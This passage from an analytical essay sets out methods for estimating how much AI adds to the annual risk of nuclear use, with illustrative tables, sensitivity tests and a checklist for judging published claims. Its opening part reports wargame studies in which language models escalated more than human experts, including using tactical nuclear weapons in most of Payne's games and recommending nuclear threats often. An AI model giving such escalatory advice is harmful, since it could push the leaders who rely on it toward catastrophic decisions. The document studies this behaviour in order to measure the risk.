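Researchers need to give people and models the same task to find out whether a model is more dangerous than the staff it would replace. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and propose collecting some from experts. They cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues that did compare language models with national-security experts, in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed with details of the scenario. But players had no nuclear options, so the study can't be used to estimate s.

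For a rough historical comparison, none of the 20 crises in Kroenig's data ended in nuclear use, which puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of use at 14% per crisis. In at least three quarters of Payne's games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. The models are probably more willing to use nuclear weapons than real leaders have been, and the games were probably more dangerous than the average real crisis. Only having people play the same games could show how much each contributes to the gap.

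Comparing models with human experts in the same wargame would be worthwhile because both would face the same artificial conditions. It would not settle the matter completely, since the human players would have nothing to lose either. If models used nuclear weapons twice as often as the experts, that ratio would be better evidence than either rate alone. It would give a value for m ÷ s, though the formula also needs the actual value of m or s.

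### From advice to a leader's decision

The largest gap in the evidence concerns k, because no model in these experiments advised a person who then had to decide. A leader who trusted the system too much might follow a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. Another might find the recommendation so shocking that they ignored the system's good advice too. Staff would probably discard many extreme suggestions before a leader saw them, which would make k very small for outright nuclear use.

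Staff and leaders are more likely to accept AI advice to make a nuclear threat than advice to use a nuclear weapon, since leaders make threats fairly often and staff may regard them as an ordinary option. The models recommended threats at least four times as often as use, and in most cases far more often. If AI advice made threats more common, and real opponents reacted to them as Payne's models did, the main danger would come from the escalation that followed. The formula would need another term to include that danger: the chance that a threat leads to use. Payne's games don't provide a realistic value for this term, because both sides were language models.

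A direct test would randomly assign officials to face the same simulated crisis with or without a language model's advice, then compare their decisions. It could count threats, conventional strikes and requests for more information, which are common enough to measure with a few hundred participants if the effect is large. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of this kind, in which people and models work together over several turns. Until researchers run them, an analyst has to treat k as a judgement and should show how the final estimate changes when k is ten times larger or smaller.

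## Putting an estimate together and checking it

Several of the inputs needed to estimate AI's effect are still judgements, so an analyst should write out the whole calculation to see which judgements the answer depends on. The example below covers hostile nuclear use anywhere in the world in one year. All its rates and multipliers are chosen to illustrate the method, so the results should not be quoted as findings.

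### From three routes to one share

Suppose the annual rates without AI would be 0.30% for deliberate use, 0.10% for inadvertent use and 0.02% for accidental use. The total is 0.42%, close to the 0.4% a year implied by the experts' 2024 medians for deliberate and inadvertent detonations.

Adding the rates is a slight approximation, because it counts years with more than one kind of use more than once. The exact chance of at least one is

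1 − 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9998 = 0.4196%.

Adding the rates works only when they are small. If they were a hundred times higher, the sum would be 42% but the true figure would be 38%. Each kind of attack must also be counted under only one route, so an analyst has to assign borderline cases consistently.

The next step is to multiply each rate by a number representing AI's effect on it. The central multiplier for inadvertent use is 1.5, from the earlier example in which AI halved the false alarms reaching a leader but tripled the chance of launch per alarm. For deliberate use it is 1.1, on the assumption that AI makes wars between nuclear-armed states slightly more likely or harder to contain. For accidental use it is 1.0, on the assumption that AI has no effect.

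The low case assumes that AI mostly improves warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that better warning would reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms. A surprise attack would then be less likely to succeed, which is a reason to set the deliberate multiplier slightly below 1 too. The high case assumes strong automation bias, faster wars and more commanders with authority to launch.

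| | Without AI | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0.30% | × 0.95 = 0.285% | × 1.1 = 0.33% | × 1.5 = 0.45% |
| Inadvertent | 0.10% | × 0.7 = 0.07% | × 1.5 = 0.15% | × 3 = 0.30% |
| Accidental | 0.02% | × 1.0 = 0.02% | × 1.0 = 0.02% | × 1.2 = 0.024% |
| Total | 0.42% | 0.375% | 0.50% | 0.774% |
| Excess risk | – | −0.045 points | 0.08 points | 0.354 points |
| Attributable share | – | −12% | 16% | 46% |

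In the central case, AI causes one extra nuclear attack every 1,250 years on average. Over 20 years, it raises the chance of nuclear use from 8.1% to 9.5%. Inadvertent use makes up less than a quarter of the risk without AI but more than 60% of the risk AI adds, because its multiplier is much larger than those for other kinds of use.

The table has more decimal places than a real estimate would justify. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace advises forecasters to give one significant figure, or the nearest order of magnitude, and to state their uncertainty prominently. A fair summary of this example is that the risk is about 0.5% a year and AI's share could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly half. Rounding should come last, because dividing a rounded excess of 0.1 percentage points by 0.5% would give a share of 20% instead of 16%.

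### Changing one choice at a time

Suppose the whole multiplier for inadvertent use comes from AI in NC3, and the comparison world lacks only that AI. The inadvertent rate falls back to 0.10%, but the deliberate rate stays at 0.33%. The risk in the comparison world is then 0.45%, so the excess is 0.05 percentage points. AI's share drops from 16% to 10%, although nothing about the actual world has changed.

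That 10% lies between the 7% and 20% reductions that superforecasters and experts expected from a moratorium on risky AI in NC3. This agreement isn't evidence for the example, because the example's inputs are invented and the survey asked about a nuclear catastrophe. The other 6% comes from AI outside NC3, where there is less evidence. SIPRI (2025) says the risk of nuclear escalation from AI that is not directly part of nuclear systems is relatively underexplored.

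Changing the baseline has the opposite effect. If all three rates without AI are scaled equally, the excess changes but the share does not.

| Baseline | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Excess risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.04 points | 16% |
| Original | 0.42% | 0.50% | 0.08 points | 16% |
| Triple | 1.26% | 1.50% | 0.24 points | 16% |

But if only the inadvertent rate doubled, to 0.20%, AI's share of the risk would rise to 20%, because more of the risk would come from the route that AI affects most.

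The proportions in the example are open to dispute. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the experts' medians for the three kinds of detonation were nearly equal, while the superforecasters, like the example, put most of the risk on deliberate use. Dividing each set of forecasts by the central multipliers to remove AI's effect gives an AI share of 16% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. The experts' share matches the example's because they put more weight than the example does on both inadvertent use, which AI raises, and accidental use, which it does not affect. The survey's accidental category also includes some detonations that are not hostile use.

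AI's share of the risk also depends on whether the event being estimated is any nuclear use or a catastrophe. Multiplying the median expert's 5% forecast of catastrophe by four, three and one gives rough chances of 20%, 15% and 5% that the three kinds of use lead to one. In the central case, these chances give an annual rate of catastrophe of 0.076% without AI and 0.0895% with it, so AI's share is 15%. If AI also made any nuclear use 20% more likely to grow into a catastrophe, the rate with AI would be 0.107% and AI's share 29%, while its share of nuclear use would still be 16%.

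### From single values to distributions

Low, central and high cases are hard to interpret without probabilities. Suppose each multiplier has a 25% chance of taking its low value, a 50% chance of taking its central value and a 25% chance of taking its high value. The result then depends on whether the multipliers are correlated.

| | All three move together | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual risk with AI | 0.54% | 0.54% |
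| Chance that AI lowers the risk | 25% | 6% |
| Chance that AI's share is above 40% | 25% | 6% |

The average is the same in both columns because the total is the sum of the routes. Assuming independence makes extreme totals look much less likely, because a higher value on one route often offsets a low value on another.

The multipliers probably move together. Rendall and colleagues describe how a race for advanced AI could speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which could raise the rates of both deliberate and inadvertent use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI makes it easier to find and destroy nuclear weapons, their owners may move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. That would make a mistaken launch more likely, and the same technology would also make a deliberate first strike more tempting.

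*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) traces how smaller wars could lead to wars between great powers and other disasters as AI advances. Five factors recur in the pathways it describes: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities and the erosion of norms. An analyst could simulate factors like these first and let each one affect several multipliers.

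Some effects of AI would push the multipliers in opposite directions. Better sensors might lower the multiplier for inadvertent use by reducing false alarms, but raise the one for deliberate use by making hidden missiles easier to find. With the low value for inadvertent use and the high value for deliberate use, the total would be 0.54% and AI's share 22%. So even if AI works well, not every multiplier will necessarily be low.

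Correlation matters even more when an analyst multiplies several steps along one route. Suppose AI is equally likely to halve or double the chance of war, and equally likely to halve or double the chance that a war turns nuclear. On average, the risk of nuclear war rises by a factor of 1.6 if the two effects are independent and 2.1 if they always move together.

A fuller analysis would replace the three values with continuous distributions. The log-normal is a common choice for rates and multipliers, because it excludes negative values and treats doubling and halving as equally large changes. For example, a log-normal with 90% of its probability between 0.7 and 3 has a median of 1.45, close to the central multiplier for inadvertent use. The calculation then runs as follows:

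1. Draw a baseline rate for each route.
2. Draw the multipliers, with the chosen correlations.
3. Calculate the risk with and without AI from the same baseline rates.
4. Record both risks and the difference, and repeat several thousand times.

Each run must use the same baseline in both worlds. Suppose the total baseline has a median of 0.42% and a 90% range from a fifth of that to five times that. If the analyst drew it separately for each world, AI would seem to cut the risk at least tenfold in about 4% of runs, even with the central multipliers held fixed. The analyst must also say whether 0.42% is the median or the mean, because with a range this wide, a median of 0.42% implies a mean of 0.68%.

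The average share across the runs is not the same as the average excess risk divided by the average risk. In the three-value example, if the multipliers move together, the probability-weighted average of the three shares is 16%. The average excess risk is 0.117 percentage points and the average risk is 0.537%, and dividing the first by the second gives 22%. The 22% is the proportion of expected nuclear attacks that are due to AI. It is higher than 16% because the high case has about twice as many expected attacks as the low case and so should count for more.

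It is hard to know how wide the distributions should be. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops at which 36 forecasters and specialists estimated how hypothetical crises might escalate, step by step, to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Many of the smallest estimates probably meant "practically impossible". But even eight forecasters with excellent records, asked in March 2022 about the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month, gave answers from 0.02% down to 0.000000005%. A baseline range of a factor of five either way is narrow by comparison.

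### Finding the input that matters most

The simplest method is to move one input across its range while keeping the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Excess risk (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent multiplier | 0.7 to 3 | 0 to 0.23 | 0% to 35% |
| Deliberate multiplier | 0.95 to 1.5 | 0.035 to 0.20 | 8% to 32% |
| Accidental multiplier | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.080 to 0.084 | 16% to 17% |
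| All baseline rates | A fifth to five times | 0.016 to 0.40 | 16% |

The estimated share of risk due to AI depends most on the multiplier for inadvertent use, while the excess risk depends most on the baseline. Further work on accidental use would hardly change either estimate.

The range for each input must reflect how uncertain it is, because testing too narrow a range can make an estimate seem more stable than it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a different event, nuclear "breakout", in which a state rushes to build a nuclear weapon. It assumes 0.05 attempts a year and reports that its ten-year results are stable when that rate changes by 20% either way. In the present example, the share also looks fairly stable when the inadvertent multiplier changes by 20%, moving only between 11% and 21%. Over the multiplier's full range, however, the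 share moves between 0% and 35%.

The Carnegie Endowment's study uses another measure, the "return on risk reduction investment", which is the percentage by which the final risk falls if one input falls by 1%. In the central case, cutting the deliberate multiplier by 1% lowers the total by 0.66%, compared with 0.30% for the inadvertent multiplier and 0.04% for the accidental one. The deliberate route ranks first on this measure because it makes up two thirds of the total.

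The two rankings serve different purposes. A researcher who wants a better estimate of AI's share should start with the inadvertent multiplier, since it is the most uncertain. A government that could cut either multiplier by the same percentage should choose the deliberate one, although it may be harder to change. The Carnegie Endowment's participants often struggled to suggest a practical way to make the steps with the highest returns less likely. These were mostly late steps, such as the one from American nuclear use to a nuclear attack on an American state.

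Varying the inputs doesn't test the structure of the model, and experts may disagree about that too. On average, workshop participants gave the route they thought most likely a 70–75% chance of being how an all-out war would come about. But for each crisis, they named between five and eight different routes as the most likely. An analyst can ask several people to draw their own routes and then run the calculation separately for each person's version.

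### Counting AI twice

Suppose a forecaster who knows that armed forces use AI puts the risk at 0.50% a year, with 0.33% deliberate, 0.15% inadvertent and 0.02% accidental. Applying the central multipliers to these figures would count AI's effect twice and raise the total to 0.61%. The right calculation divides each rate by its multiplier, which gives a total of 0.42% without AI.

Recent forecasts almost certainly include some AI. Participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues who gave high forecasts often mentioned new military technologies among their reasons. Some forecasts include AI only in part, because the forecaster was unsure whether armed forces would adopt it. One forecaster quoted by Wehsener and colleagues in 2022 thought there was a 60% chance that American NC3 would include neural networks by 2028. If someone with that belief expected adoption to multiply an inadvertent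 rate of 0.10% by 1.5, they would forecast

0.10% × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5) = 0.13%.

If forecasters learn that the systems were in use, they should raise their forecast to 0.15%. Multiplying 0.13% by 1.5 would give 0.195%, which is too high. The best remedy is to ask forecasters for the risk both with and without AI, so that nobody has to guess what their baseline includes.

An estimate can also count the same effect of AI twice, through different pathways. Suppose shorter decision times raise the inadvertent rate by 20% and automation bias raises it by 25%, for a combined multiplier of 1.5. If the analyst then adds a pathway for the AI race, whose only effect on this route is that same shortening of decision times, the 20% is counted twice and the multiplier becomes 1.8. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own model. They also note that treating pathways separately understates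 the total when the pathways reinforce one another.

The survey's policy questions give an idea of how large such overlaps can be. Multiplying the experts' median relative risks for the six general policies gives 0.35, but their median estimate for all six together was 0.5. An analyst with six separate AI pathways should also ask for a judgement of their combined effect and compare it with the product of the separate estimates.

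### A checklist for other people's figures

Anyone who meets a claim about AI and nuclear risk can ask six questions.

1. Event: does the claim concern any nuclear use, an exchange, a catastrophe or extinction?
2. Period: is it about next year, the next twenty years or an unspecified future?
3. Comparison world: which AI systems are absent, and what replaces them?
4. Direction: does the claim allow for ways in which AI could lower the risk?
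5. Source of each multiplier: does it come from data, an experiment, a survey, an analogy or a guess?
6. Range: how far could the figure move if the weakest input were wrong?

People can easily confuse the probability that AI raises the risk of nuclear use with the size of the increase. Kempkey and colleagues warn that when they call an increase "highly likely", they mean only that the risk would rise. Someone could be 95% sure that AI raises the risk and still think the increase is only 1%.

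Two recent claims show how the checklist works. In June 2026 an article in AI Frontiers argued that AI "is making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war". In September 2026 Daryl Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association that AI systems able to improve themselves and act on their own "will only increase the risks of catastrophic outcomes".

| | AI Frontiers | Arms Control Association |
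|---|---|---|
| Event | Nuclear war, of no stated size | "Catastrophic outcomes", undefined |
| Period | The present, with no end date | After new systems arrive in the "near future" |
| Comparison world | Unstated, but it must lack the AI arms race | Apparently a world with restrained use of AI |
| Direction | Upwards through arms racing, miscalculation and speed | Upwards only |
| Source of multipliers | Historical analogies and shorter warning times | Automation bias, shorter decision times and one reported attack |
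| Range | None | None |

Neither claim contains a probability, and neither article set out to estimate one. Both could be right about the direction, but a reader can't get AI's share of the risk from either.

Kimball's comparison differs from the one in the worked example. He objects to "unconstrained" use and "reckless integration", so he may be comparing careless with careful adoption. Careless adoption could be much more dangerous than careful adoption even if AI as a whole lowered the risk. He writes that India used autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting against nuclear-related sites in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Even if that is accurate, a multiplier cannot be estimated from a single attack that did not lead to nuclear retaliation. Kimball also cites the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which makes a broader claim. It includes job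 losses and economic competition among the ways AI could worsen relations between nuclear-armed states, so testing its claim would mean removing civilian AI from the comparison as well.

The AI Frontiers article shows why claims are worth checking against their sources. It says that language models in Payne's games "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but that figure is the rate of nuclear signalling, not nuclear use. The article also attributes this year's move of the Doomsday Clock to fear of AI in nuclear decisions, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives many other reasons. These errors make AI's role in existing warnings look larger than it is, but they don't undermine the article's main argument that AI will affect nuclear risk through human decisions.

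One of the article's points, that boost-glide weapons leave less time to check a warning, is specific enough to turn into a multiplier. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, with an average of 3.5 minutes to explain an alarm, cutting the available time from 15 minutes to nine raises the chance that an alarm is still unexplained from 1.4% to 7.6%, or about 5.5 times. If one dangerous false alarm in 20 appeared to involve such a weapon, and the others were unaffected, the multiplier for inadvertent use would be

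0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5.5 ≈ 1.23.

With the baseline rates above and no other effect of AI, the total risk would rise from 0.42% to about 0.44%, and AI's share of it would be 5%. Even a 5% share requires attributing all of the lost time to AI.
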